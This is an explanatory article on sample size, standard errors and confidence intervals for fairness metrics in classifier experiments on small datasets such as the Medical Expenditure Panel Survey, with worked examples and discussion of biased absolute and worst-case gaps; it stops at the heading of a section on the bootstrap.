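# Sample Size and Confidence Intervals in Fairness Experiments on Small Datasets such as the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey

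## The survey, the prediction task and the fairness measures

Fairness experiments in machine learning test whether a classifier, a program that sorts people into two classes, works equally well for different groups. Researchers train the classifier on a table of records, measure its errors and positive decisions in each group, and compare methods meant to narrow the differences between groups. A different sample of people from the same population would give a somewhat larger or smaller difference, and on a small dataset this variation can be as large as the effect under study. A method can therefore look fairer than other methods, or no better than they are, by chance. Confidence intervals indicate how much the measured difference could vary from sample to sample.

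Researchers run fairness experiments on public datasets such as the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a US government health survey. MEPS has data on tens of thousands of people, but some of the rates that matter for fairness are calculated from only a few hundred of them.

### The survey

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs MEPS. According to AHRQ's *Survey Background*, the survey began in 1996 and covers the health services Americans use, how often they use them, what the services cost and who pays. The fairness benchmark comes from the survey's Household Component, a set of interviews in which one person answers for every member of a household. A contractor, Westat, collects the data.

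Each year AHRQ selects a new panel of households from those that took part in the previous year's National Health Interview Survey, another federal survey. Interviewers then question each household five times over two years. AHRQ's *MEPS-HC Panel Design and Data Collection Process* gives the timetable: rounds 1 to 3 supply the data for the first calendar year and rounds 3 to 5 the data for the second, with round 3 straddling the two. (Panels 23 and 24 ran to nine rounds, because the pandemic had reduced the number of cases for 2020.)

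A new panel starts every year, so each year's data include two panels. AHRQ's *MEPS HC-174 2015 Full Year Population Characteristics* (2017) covers 35,427 people, some from Panel 19 in its second year and some from Panel 20 in its first. The next year's file, AHRQ's *MEPS HC-184* (2018), covers 34,655 people from Panels 20 and 21. Panel 20 is in both files, so stacking them counts many of its members twice.

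### The prediction task

MEPS became a fairness benchmark through AI Fairness 360, an open-source Python package from IBM Research that offers fairness metrics and methods in one interface (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018). The package came with seven ready-made datasets, three of them versions of MEPS, but the experiments in the paper introducing it used other data.

A tutorial notebook from the AIF360 toolkit sets out the task. In its scenario, a data scientist builds a score to pick people for care management, and nurses review the recommendations. The classifier identifies people with ten or more medical visits in a year, about 17% of each panel. Ten is also roughly the average, so a minority of very frequent users must be pulling the average up. The notebook treats the positive label as the favorable one because it brings extra care.

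The "visits" added up for the label are office visits, hospital outpatient visits, emergency room visits, nights in hospital and days of home health care. Under AHRQ's definitions, office visits include those to chiropractors, optometrists, physical therapists and social workers. Home care includes help from unpaid caregivers who live elsewhere, and two caregivers on the same day count as two days. A ten-night hospital stay therefore makes someone a high user, and so do ten sessions of physical therapy. Some people, such as newborns, belong to the survey's population for only part of the year. Their visits are counted only for that part, but the threshold is still ten.

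The protected attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups, is usually race. AIF360's loader for Panel 19 codes non-Hispanic White people as White and everyone else as non-White. The classifier uses 41 variables, which expand to 138 columns and cover race, age, sex, region, diagnoses, self-rated health, physical and cognitive limitations, employment, poverty level and insurance. Most describe the same year as the visits, so the task is closer to recognizing high users than to forecasting them.

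| Panel | Year of data | People | High-use rate, non-White ÷ White | Role in the notebook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 2015 | 15,830 | 0.48 (training half) | Training, validation and test |
| 20 | 2015 | 17,570 | 0.55 | First simulated deployment, then retraining |
| 21 | 2016 | 15,675 | 0.48 | Second simulated deployment |

The three panels together contain 49,075 people. Panels 19 and 20 have about 2,000 fewer people combined than AHRQ's file for 2015, probably in part because the toolkit drops rows with missing values. The survey has continued, but the benchmark still uses the same panels: a second AIF360 loader accepts only Panels 19, 20 and 21.

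The notebook prints no counts by race and label, which are the numbers one would need to work out how precise its results are. The ratios in the table cannot replace them, because they use AHRQ's survey weights. (One can tell from what happens after reweighing, a method that changes only the weights of the training rows: the ratio becomes exactly 1 without a change to any label.)

### Racial disparities in MEPS spending

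People's use of care can differ from their need for it. Obermeyer and Mullainathan studied an algorithm that guided health decisions for about 70 million people in the United States, and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. They attributed this to the algorithm's use of spending as a proxy for need. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) looked for the same pattern in MEPS. Their task differs from the ten-visit one in that they compared non-Hispanic White and non-Hispanic Black respondents, and defined a high-cost person as someone in the top tenth of spending in the panel's second year.

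In Panel 20, Black respondents averaged about $4,000 in spending and White respondents $5,900. Only 7.1% of Black respondents were in the top tenth by spending, compared with 10.7% of White respondents. Black respondents in the top tenth were in worse health than their White counterparts, averaging 4.91 nights in hospital against 2.61. A logistic regression trained on Panel 19 reproduced the gap in Panel 20, placing 6.8% of Black and 10.7% of White respondents in its predicted top tenth. After reweighing, the figures were 11% and 9.9%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of actual positives and actual negatives that a classifier gets right, fell slightly, from just under 73% to a little over 71%.

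The spending gap appears in both panels that Singh and Ramamurthy examined, but some of the finer comparisons are less reliable. In Panel 20, Black members of the top spending tenth made more emergency visits than White members (0.83 against 0.62 a year), but in Panel 19 they made fewer (0.74 against 0.81). The figures for Black members come from only about 7% of Black respondents, and Singh and Ramamurthy give no standard errors, so the reversal could be chance or a real difference between years.

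### Rates and fairness criteria

The table below shows invented counts for a test set of 3,000 people, similar to a 20% split of one MEPS panel (the notebook's test set from Panel 19 has 3,166 people).

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| High users | 300 | 210 | 510 |
| High users the classifier finds (true positives) | 150 | 84 | 234 |
| High users it misses (false negatives) | 150 | 126 | 276 |
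| Other people it labels high users (false positives) | 60 | 84 | 144 |
| Other people it labels correctly (true negatives) | 840 | 1,506 | 2,346 |
| Selection rate | 0.175 | 0.093 | 0.126 |
| True positive rate | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| False positive rate | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| Accuracy | 0.825 | 0.883 | 0.86 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the classifier labels positive, 210 of 1,200 people in Group A. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of actual positives that it labels positive, 150 of 300 in Group A. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that it labels positive, 60 of 900 in Group A. A *disparity* is the difference or ratio between two groups' values of any such rate.

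Accuracy is a poor guide to fairness here. The classifier finds a smaller share of Group B's high users, yet it is more accurate for Group B because that group has more people who are not high users, and they are easy to classify correctly. A program that labeled nobody a high user would have an accuracy of 0.83 on the whole test set.

Three criteria recur in the literature:

- *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates. The example misses it by 0.082, or by a ratio of 0.53.
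- *Equal opportunity* requires equal TPRs. The example misses it by 0.10.
- *Equalized odds* requires equal TPRs and equal FPRs. The FPRs differ by only 0.014, but the TPRs already break the criterion.

The fairness criteria can conflict. A perfect classifier would satisfy equalized odds but would still select 25% of Group A and 11.7% of Group B, the share of high users in each group. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on whether one trusts the label. If a group uses less care than it needs, as Singh and Ramamurthy's results suggest for Black Americans, a classifier with equal TPRs on a label based on use will reproduce that shortfall.

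A *fairness method* is a procedure meant to reduce a disparity. Preprocessing methods act before training. Reweighing, for example, gives more weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer in the training data than they would be if group and label were unrelated. Inprocessing methods act during training. The prejudice remover, for example, adds a penalty for discrimination to the quantity the classifier minimizes. Postprocessing methods adjust a trained model's outputs without changing the model, for instance by changing some predicted labels at random with probabilities chosen to equalize error rates across groups.

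AIF360's notebook tries the first two kinds on MEPS. On the Panel 19 test set it gives these results, where a negative TPR difference means that the classifier finds a smaller share of non-White high users:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Selection rate, non-White ÷ White | TPR, non-White − White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.776 | 0.43 | −0.223 |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.49 | −0.114 |
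| Logistic regression, reweighed | 0.754 | 0.75 | −0.004 |
| Random forest, reweighed | 0.759 | 0.57 | −0.061 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.688 | 0.84 | +0.148 |

The prejudice remover is the fairest of the five by selection rates, and the only one above the notebook's target ratio of 0.8, but it is second worst by TPRs, this time at the expense of White high users. The toolkit's *average odds difference*, the mean of the TPR and FPR differences, is only 0.052 because the FPR difference has the opposite sign and cancels some of the TPR difference.

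The choice of people matters too. The first logistic regression, at the same decision threshold, has a TPR difference of −0.161 on the 4,749 people of the validation set and −0.223 on the test set. Both sets are random parts of one panel. Balanced accuracy moved by 0.013 between them and the TPR difference by 0.062, which is more than the 0.052 that reweighing took off the random forest's difference. (The two comparisons are not quite alike. Both forests face the same test people, so some of the luck cancels.)

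In the notebook's simulated deployment, the reweighed logistic regression has a selection-rate ratio of 0.81 on Panel 20 and 0.74 on Panel 21. AIF360's developers treat this drop as drift and retrain the model. They give no standard errors, so a reader cannot tell how much of the drop reflects a change in the population rather than sampling error.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The *standard error* of an estimate is the standard deviation that the estimate would have over repeated samples. A *confidence interval* turns it into a range, which a researcher computes by a rule that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For a share p measured on n people drawn at random, the simplest rule is

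95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where the square root is the standard error. Group A's TPR is 0.50 on 300 people, so its standard error is 0.029 and its interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.56. The n in the formula is 300, not 1,200 or 3,000, because only the group's actual high users enter its TPR.

*Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. If a rule is meant to give 95% coverage but gives 88%, its intervals are too narrow. The simple rule assumes that people are independent and equally weighted. MEPS meets neither assumption because it includes whole households and uses unequal survey weights.

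The interval also describes only *test-sampling error*, the error that arises because the test set is a finite sample of people. It treats the classifier as fixed, so it leaves out *training variation*, the differences in results that arise because another random seed, data split or training set would produce a somewhat different classifier. Both are distinct from *statistical bias*, the amount by which an estimate is wrong on average. The fairness literature often uses "bias" to mean unfairness, but an estimate of a disparity can be statistically biased even when the classifier is perfectly fair.

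### In what sense MEPS is small

The three MEPS panels together have 49,075 rows, which is not small by the usual standards of fairness research. Adult, the dominant dataset in the field, has 48,842. It comes from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. They proposed replacing it with tasks built from the American Community Survey, which have between 620,937 and 3,236,107 rows on 2018 data for the whole country, or 13 to 66 times as many as the MEPS panels. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, intervals on those tasks would be roughly a quarter to an eighth as wide, other things equal. However, Ding and colleagues found that more data does not necessarily reduce the disparities themselves.

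Bellamy and colleagues saw the effect of dataset size when they repeated each analysis on 25 random splits of the data. Fairness metrics varied far more from split to split than accuracy did, and the spread was substantially larger on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, than on the larger datasets.

The row count can still mislead, because the precision of a rate depends on how many people are used to calculate it. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with its original income figures and varied the income threshold. At high thresholds, the number of rows stayed the same but few people counted as positive, and the confidence intervals for equal opportunity became so wide that it was hard to compare fairness methods.

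Experiments on MEPS reach the same limit sooner because they may test on only part of one panel. The notebook's test set from Panel 19 has 3,166 people. At the 17% rate, about 540 of them would be high users, and these are then divided by race. The invented example has 300 high users in Group A and 210 in Group B. If the classifier had found 21 more of Group B's high users (0.7% of the test set), the two true positive rates would have been equal.

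## Why a gap between groups is measured less precisely than accuracy

In the invented example, accuracy and the TPR gap (the difference between the two groups' true positive rates) are calculated for the same classifier and the same 3,000 people. The standard error is about 0.006 for accuracy and 0.044 for the TPR gap, about seven times as large. The TPR gap is measured less precisely because it compares two small subsets of those people, and because the classifier's results vary more within those subsets.

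### The two standard errors

Score each person in the test set 1 if the classifier labels them correctly and 0 if it does not. Accuracy is the average of these scores. If the true accuracy is a, one person's score has variance a(1 − a): a score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the mean square is also a, and subtracting the squared mean leaves a − a². Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n:

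variance of accuracy = a(1 − a) / n

With a = 0.86 and n = 3,000, the variance is 0.00004 and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0063.

The same reasoning applies to the TPR of one group, except that only the group's high users count. If the true rate is t and the group has P high users, the variance is t(1 − t) / P. The two groups consist of different people, so a lucky draw in one tells us nothing about the draw in the other, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances:

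variance of the TPR gap = t_A(1 − t_A) / P_A + t_B(1 − t_B) / P_B

In the example, the variance is 0.25/300 + 0.24/210 = 0.00198, so the standard error is 0.044. Group B contributes 58% of the variance even though it has 600 more people than Group A, because it has 90 fewer high users.

This derivation treats the number of high users as fixed, but another random sample of 3,000 people would contain a slightly different number. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023; not the Singh who studied MEPS spending) account for this in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*. They write the TPR as a ratio of two averages, the share of the group that is a true positive and the share that is positive, and apply the delta method, which approximates a smooth function by its slope. Their formula is the same as the one above, with the expected number of positives in place of the actual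 number. The approximation is close here because group B's count of high users would vary around 210 with a standard deviation of about 14, which raises the variance of its TPR by less than half a percent.

### Where the factor of seven comes from

Three changes turn the standard error of accuracy into that of the TPR gap, and one can make them one at a time.

| Quantity | Standard error | Increase |
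| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all 3,000 people | 0.0063 | |
| Difference between groups of 1,200 and 1,800, same variance per person | 0.0129 | × 2.0 |
| Difference between groups of 300 and 210, same variance per person | 0.0312 | × 2.4 |
| Difference between groups of 300 and 210, with the variance of the actual TPRs | 0.0445 | × 1.4 |

The gap between two groups of equal size has twice the standard error of accuracy on the whole test set. Each group has half the people, so its estimate has twice the variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances. The gap therefore has four times the variance, which doubles the standard error. The increase is larger when the groups are unequal. If one group has a share p of the people, the multiplier is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2.04 for the example's 40% and 3.3 for a group that makes up 10% of the test set.

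Counting only high users leaves 17% of the people, which multiplies the standard error by about 1/√0.17, or 2.4. This multiplier depends on the prediction task. It would be 1.4 if half the people were positive and 4.5 if one in twenty were.

The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from the rates. The product t(1 − t) is largest, at 0.25, when t is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as t approaches 0 or 1. The classifier's accuracy of 0.86 gives 0.12 per person, while TPRs of 0.50 and 0.40 give 0.25 and 0.24. For a given number of high users, TPRs are therefore least precise when the classifier finds about half of them. If it found 90% of them in both groups, the standard error of the gap would fall to 0.027.

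The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it by a factor of seven takes about 49 times as many people. Measuring the TPR gap as precisely as accuracy is measured now would require a test set of about 148,000 people, three times the number in all three MEPS panels combined.

Fairness papers often report balanced accuracy instead of accuracy, which makes the difference in precision smaller. Half of balanced accuracy is the TPR over all 510 high users, so its standard error in the example is 0.011. The standard error of the TPR gap is four times as large. The ratio was similar in AIF360's notebook, where the TPR difference changed almost five times as much as balanced accuracy between the validation and test sets, although a single pair of numbers could have this ratio by luck.

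### How the penalty differs between measures

The formula for the TPR gap works for any rate if one replaces the high users with the people in that rate's denominator. The table below includes one new rate, *precision* (or positive predictive value), the share of people the model labels positive who really are positive.

| Gap between Groups A and B | People counted in A and B | Size of gap | Standard error | Relative to accuracy's |
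| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 1,200 and 1,800 | 0.082 | 0.013 | 2.0 |
| TPR | 300 and 210 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 7.0 |
| FPR | 900 and 1,590 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 1.6 |
| Precision | 210 and 168 | 0.214 | 0.050 | 7.8 |

The FPR gap has the smallest standard error in the table because most people are not high users, which makes the denominators large, and because rates of 5% to 7% have a low variance per person. But the evidence for this gap is weaker than for the other two, since it is only 1.4 times its standard error, compared with 2.2 times for the TPR gap and 6.3 times for the selection-rate gap. Equalized odds combines the TPR and FPR gaps, so on a task like this one its uncertainty comes almost entirely from the TPRs.

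*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that the estimated selection-rate gap is approximately normally distributed in large samples, so its standard error is enough to describe how it would vary from sample to sample.

The difference in precision between the TPR gap and the selection-rate gap is smaller when positives are common. Singh and colleagues trained an income classifier on American Community Survey data, and it labeled 35% of Black and 44% of White people as high earners. Detecting the TPR gap took about 1.6 times as many people as detecting the selection-rate gap. After adjusting for the slightly different sizes of the two gaps, this means the TPR gap has a little over twice the variance. In the invented example, where 17% of people are positive, it has 12 times the variance.

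*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) reports a simulation of a harder case. One group made up 20% of the data, 20% of each group was positive, and the true TPRs were 0.95 and 0.90. The simulation needed at least 96,000 labeled people for a 95% chance of estimating the gap of 0.05 to within 0.01. The formula above gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the lower TPR. The smaller group then accounts for 88% of the variance, so adding people from the larger group would barely make the estimate more precise.

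Dividing one rate by the other, as many fairness metrics do, changes the picture again. For a ratio r of two rates, the delta method gives

standard error of r ≈ r × √( (1 − t_A) / (t_A P_A) + (1 − t_B) / (t_B P_B) )

In the example, the ratio of TPRs is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.082, 13 times that of accuracy. The ratio of selection rates is 0.53 with a standard error of 0.052, 8 times that of accuracy, while the difference in selection rates has a standard error 2 times that of accuracy. Dividing by a rate close to zero magnifies small errors, so ratios of rare outcomes are especially unstable.

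### Predictive parity and its random denominator

*Predictive parity* requires equal precision in both groups. The denominator of precision is the number of people labeled positive, which depends on the classifier. In the example, the classifier labels 210 people positive in Group A, of whom 150 are high users, and 168 in Group B, of whom 84 are high users.

The denominator of the TPR also changes from one random sample to the next, but it is the same for every classifier tested on the same people, and a researcher can count it before training anything. The denominator of precision is the number of people the classifier labels positive, so it is known only after the classifier has been run, and it may differ between two fairness methods tested on the same 3,000 people. A method that labels fewer people in a group positive leaves fewer from whom to estimate that group's precision, and if it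 labels nobody positive, precision is undefined.

The variance formula is still a good approximation when the number of people labeled positive is in the hundreds. With only a handful, the randomness of the denominator matters, and the formula is a rough guide at best. (In the table of variances in Singh and colleagues' tutorial, the row for precision has the TPR where precision should be, apparently by mistake.)

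### Predicting occupations from biographies

Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, measured how much three gender gaps vary in practice. They used Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 online biographies labeled with the author's gender and one of 28 occupations. They drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. For each sample, they trained a separate DistilBERT language model to predict occupation and kept 30% of the biographies for testing. The smallest samples therefore had test sets of 3,000 people, the same number as in the invented example.

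Surgeons were rare in this data, and only 15% of them were women. At the four sample sizes, the test sets contained these numbers of predicted surgeons:

| Biographies in the sample | People in the test set | Predicted surgeons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 41 |
| 20,000 | 6,000 | 115 |
| 50,000 | 15,000 | 334 |
| 120,000 | 36,000 | 903 |

The gaps were unstable at the two smaller sample sizes. Most samples showed a TPR gap against female surgeons, but some showed one in their favor. When Jourdan and colleagues extended the analysis to other occupations, they had to drop those in which at least one model predicted no women or no men.

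They reported a variance close to 0.01 for the selection-rate gap, and variances of 0.1 and 0.2 for the other two measures, the TPR gap and the precision gap. (The sentence names the selection-rate measure twice, where the context calls for the TPR. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, a doctoral thesis, repeats the wording.)

These numbers are probably standard deviations rather than variances. A variance of 0.01 would mean a standard deviation of 0.1, which seems too large because under 3% of the people in each test set were predicted to be surgeons. If about half of the test set were men and half women, the gap between their selection rates could hardly exceed 0.05, even if every predicted surgeon were a man.

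The formulas lead to the same reading. A 10,000-person sample contained 51 female surgeons, so about 15 would be in the test set, along with some 87 male surgeons. Suppose that women also made up 15% of the 41 predicted surgeons, and that both genders had the same TPR and precision. The expected standard errors are then close to the reported values for the TPR and precision:

| Gender gap | Women counted | Men counted | Standard error from the formula | Reported "variance" |
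| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | about 1,500 | about 1,500 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| TPR | about 15 | about 87 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| Precision | about 6 | about 35 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

The reported spread for the selection rate is about twice what the formula gives. Each sample had its own model, so the reported figures include training variation as well as test-sampling error, which may explain the difference.

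How accurately a rate can be estimated depends mainly on its denominator. The precision gap varied more than the TPR gap because precision is divided by the 41 predicted surgeons in the test set, while the TPR is divided by the roughly 100 actual surgeons. Jourdan and colleagues instead explain the stability of the selection-rate gap by the numerators. They point out that the selection rate counts all 41 predicted surgeons, while the TPR and precision count only the 30 who really were surgeons. That explanation implies that the TPR and precision should be equally unstable, since they have the same numerator.

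They recommend the selection-rate gap for small datasets, but its spread is small partly because the selection rates are small. A gap between two rates of about 1.4% cannot vary much in absolute terms, and a standard error of 0.004 is still almost a third of the rates. The selection-rate gap also measures something different from the TPR gap. A researcher who wants to know whether a model misses more female surgeons than male ones cannot tell from the selection rates.

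### A general formula for accuracy and fairness

Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, derived a single variance formula for both kinds of measure. They gave a trained classifier a combined score, λ times its average loss (such as its error rate) plus 1 − λ times a measure of unfairness, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the relative weight of the two. Their Theorem 1 (Proposition 1 in the first version of the paper) describes how far this score, measured on m test people, is likely to be from its true value. For large m the error is approximately normal with variance V/m, where

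V = λ² × (variance of one person's loss) + (1 − λ)² × (k_A² s_A² / π_A + k_B² s_B² / π_B) + covariance terms

π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population, and s_A² and s_B² are the variances of one person's outcome within each group. The constants k_A and k_B state how strongly the unfairness measure responds to each group's rate, and for a simple difference they are 1 and −1. The covariance terms arise because the same people determine both the loss and the unfairness.

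When λ is 1, only the accuracy part remains, and V is a(1 − a), as in the earlier formula. When λ is 0, only the fairness part remains, and V for the selection-rate gap in the example is 0.144/0.4 + 0.085/0.6 = 0.50. Dividing this by 3,000 and taking the square root gives 0.013, as before.

The variance of the loss is an average of the group variances, weighted by each group's share of the population, so a small group has little influence on it. In the fairness part, each group's variance is instead divided by its share. A group with 5% of the people therefore has a weight of about 0.05 in the first calculation and 20 in the second.

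The theorem requires independent observations and an unfairness measure that changes smoothly with the group rates. The absolute difference between group rates is not smooth at zero, so the theorem does not cover this measure for a classifier whose group rates are exactly equal.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated data. In the revised paper, they used 20,000 points and ten repetitions of 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn. They varied the share of positives and the share of people in the protected group, and measured the standard deviation of a fairness score based on the ratio of the groups' false positive rates. The standard deviation rose as either share moved further from 50%.

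Another simulation, from the first version, drew 30 test sets of 1,000 people and compared the spread of the FPR ratio with and without refitting the model each time. The randomness of the fitting procedure added a negligible amount to the spread, so in that setup at least, the finite test set was a much larger source of error.

In the theorem, the group's share divides the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so for a small group it should be inversely proportional to the square root of the share. The paper instead describes the standard deviation in the simulated test as inversely proportional to the share itself. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) proves the underlying rule that the variance of a group average is inversely proportional to the group's size.

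The two versions give considerably different results when a group's share drops from 20% to 5% and the total sample stays the same. If the variance per person is equal in both groups, the theorem implies that the standard error of the gap rises by a factor of 1.8, because the small group's own standard error doubles while the larger group's shrinks slightly. If the standard error were inversely proportional to the share, it would rise by a factor of four. The simplest explanation is that the paper's statement should refer to the variance. The simulated results need not follow the square-root rule exactly, because changing the group's share also changes the model's training data and the FPR ratio is not a simple difference. But the theorem gives no reason to expect inverse proportionality.

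Agrawal and colleagues also conclude, citing their supplement, that fairness measures are usually an order of magnitude more uncertain than accuracy. The results on nine real datasets in the paper's first version are more mixed. Without any fairness method, the standard deviation of the fairness ratio was between 1 and 17 times that of accuracy. On MEPS, it was 0.006 for the fairness ratio and 0.001 for accuracy. These figures come from repeated cross-validation on the same people, so they do not measure how much the results would change with a new sample.

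For MEPS they used the ratio of *false omission rates*, the share of people predicted negative who are actually positive. In the invented example, this ratio has a standard error of 0.058, nine times that of accuracy. It is therefore reasonable to expect a standard error about ten times that of accuracy for ratios and for gaps that depend on a few hundred positives. For differences in selection rates or false positive rates, the standard error is only about twice that of accuracy.

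## Why absolute and worst-case gaps overstate unfairness in small samples

The standard errors in the previous section are for signed gaps, such as Group A's TPR minus Group B's. Fairness papers usually report the absolute gap instead, because a disparity matters whichever group it harms. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) justifies absolute gaps as easy to interpret and standard in the field. Other papers report the largest of several absolute gaps, as *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) does across all labels and pairs of groups. Neither measure can be negative, so positive and negative sampling errors do not cancel, and both measures are too high on average in a small test set.

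### How noise alone produces a gap

Suppose that a classifier finds 46% of high users in both groups in the whole population. In a test set with 300 high users in Group A and 210 in Group B, as in the invented example, the signed TPR gap then has a standard error of 0.045. One test set might give a gap of +0.04 and another −0.04. The two signed gaps average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.04. For errors that follow a normal distribution around zero,

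expected absolute gap = √(2/π) × standard error ≈ 0.80 × standard error

which is 0.036 in the example. About a quarter of test sets would show a gap of more than 0.05, and one in twenty would show more than 0.088, although the classifier treats the groups equally by this measure.

The bias shrinks as the true gap grows, because fewer test sets give a gap with the wrong sign:

| True TPR gap | Average absolute gap in the test set | Statistical bias |
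| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | less than 0.001 |

The bias is negligible once the true gap exceeds about two standard errors. Below that, very different true gaps can produce similar measured gaps on average. For example, reducing a true gap from 0.02 to zero would lower the average measured gap by only 0.003.

Comparing two models does not cancel the biases in their estimated gaps. Ceross and Zhu (2026) give an example in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* in which an old model has a TPR of 0.50 in both groups and its replacement has TPRs of 0.50 and 0.55. With 500 positives in one group and 2,000 in the other, the estimated absolute gap is too high by an average of 0.0199 for the old model but only 0.0004 for the new one. On average, an audit would therefore find an increase in disparity of about 0.03 instead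 of the true 0.05.

Averaging the result over ten reporting periods cuts its standard deviation to less than a third but leaves the bias unchanged. Likewise, averaging absolute gaps over repeated training runs gives a more stable estimate that is still too high.

### The larger of two gaps, and the largest among several groups

Equalized odds involves two gaps, and software often reduces them to one number. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) uses the version in Fairlearn, Microsoft's open-source fairness package, which reports the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. The two gaps come from different people (actual positives and actual negatives), so their errors are independent. If both true gaps are zero,

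expected larger gap ≈ 0.80 × √(SE of TPR gap² + SE of FPR gap²)

With equal standard errors, this is 41% higher than for one gap alone. In the invented example, it is only 0.037 instead of 0.036 because the standard error of the FPR gap is much smaller than that of the other gap. Taking the larger gap therefore adds little bias on a task like the MEPS one.

Adding groups has a much larger effect. With more groups there are more chances of an extreme result, and each group has fewer people. If one divides the example's 510 high users equally among groups with the same true TPR, the expected difference between the highest and lowest measured TPR is:

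| Groups | High users in each | Expected largest TPR gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 255 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 170 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 102 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 51 | 0.215 |

For MEPS, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) divides people into three racial groups (Hispanic, non-Hispanic White and non-White) and measures the largest difference in TPR or FPR between any two. With three groups, the largest gap is half the sum of the three pairwise absolute gaps. If the true rates are equal, the expected value of the largest measured gap is therefore about 0.40 times the sum of the three pairwise standard errors.

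Suppose Group B in the invented example consists of two racial groups with 105 high users each. The pairwise standard errors are 0.057, 0.057 and 0.069, so the expected largest TPR gap is 0.073. This is twice the expected gap for two groups, even though the people and the predictions are the same.

Cruz and Hardt had a larger test set, the 15,675 people in Panel 21. With the same proportions and TPRs, the expected largest gap would be about 0.03. They varied the permitted disparity in steps of 0.01, so the lowest few settings would be hard to tell apart. They reported that MEPS had the widest confidence intervals of their datasets, most likely because of its size.

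The largest gap can also rise because a new group really has a different rate. When Cruz and Hardt kept only White and Black people in their census datasets, the measured disparities fell substantially. Those test sets have more than 100,000 people, so sampling error probably explains little of the drop.

*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) cites a theoretical result that a sample on the order of the number of groups divided by ε² is enough to estimate the largest gap to within ε.

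### Six ways to summarize many groups

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures that reduce the rates of many groups to one number:

| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Max-min difference | Highest group rate minus the lowest |
| Max-min ratio | Highest group rate divided by the lowest |
| Max absolute difference | Largest distance between a group's rate and the average rate |
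| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance between a group's rate and the average rate |
| Variance | Sum of the squared distances from the average, divided by the number of groups minus one |
| Generalized entropy index | An inequality measure from economics, calculated from each group's rate divided by the average |

They found all of these except the variance in papers or fairness software. They added the variance because its bias has an exact formula.

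Lum and colleagues' general argument applies Jensen's inequality to the mean absolute deviation and the max absolute difference. The inequality concerns convex functions, whose graphs bend upward, like that of x², or have an upward kink, like that of |x|. When the inputs to such a function are noisy, its average output is at least as high as its output for the average input. The argument gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

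For the variance, they derive the size as well:

expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average of the groups' squared standard errors

The sum of squared distances equals the sum of the squared rates minus K times the squared average rate, where K is the number of groups. Sampling error raises the expected square of each group's rate by that group's squared standard error. If S is the total of these squared standard errors, the first term rises by S and the second by S/K, so the expected sum of squared distances rises by S(K − 1)/K. Dividing by K − 1 gives S/K, the average squared standard error.

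The correction is to estimate this average and subtract it, treating a negative result as zero. Lum and colleagues trace it to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran. With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap. In the invented example, the measured variance of the TPRs is 0.0050 and the average squared standard error is 0.0010, so the corrected variance is 0.0040. (This corresponds to a gap of 0.09 instead of 0.10, but it does not mean that 0.09 is a better estimate of the gap itself. Noise inflates a squared gap by the same amount whatever its true size, while it hardly inflates a large absolute gap.)

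Lum and colleagues also tested all six measures by simulation. They split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, with true rates evenly spaced between a lower limit and 0.9, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. Every measure was too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups. For instance, when every group has a true accuracy of 0.9, one can calculate that the expected max-min difference is about 0.02 with 5 groups and 0.26 with 150.

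These measures can therefore mislead in comparisons between characteristics with different numbers of categories. A text classifier could seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups even if its true performance varied equally across both. Group size also matters, since a few groups of very uneven size can bias these measures more than many groups of equal size.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap repeats the error

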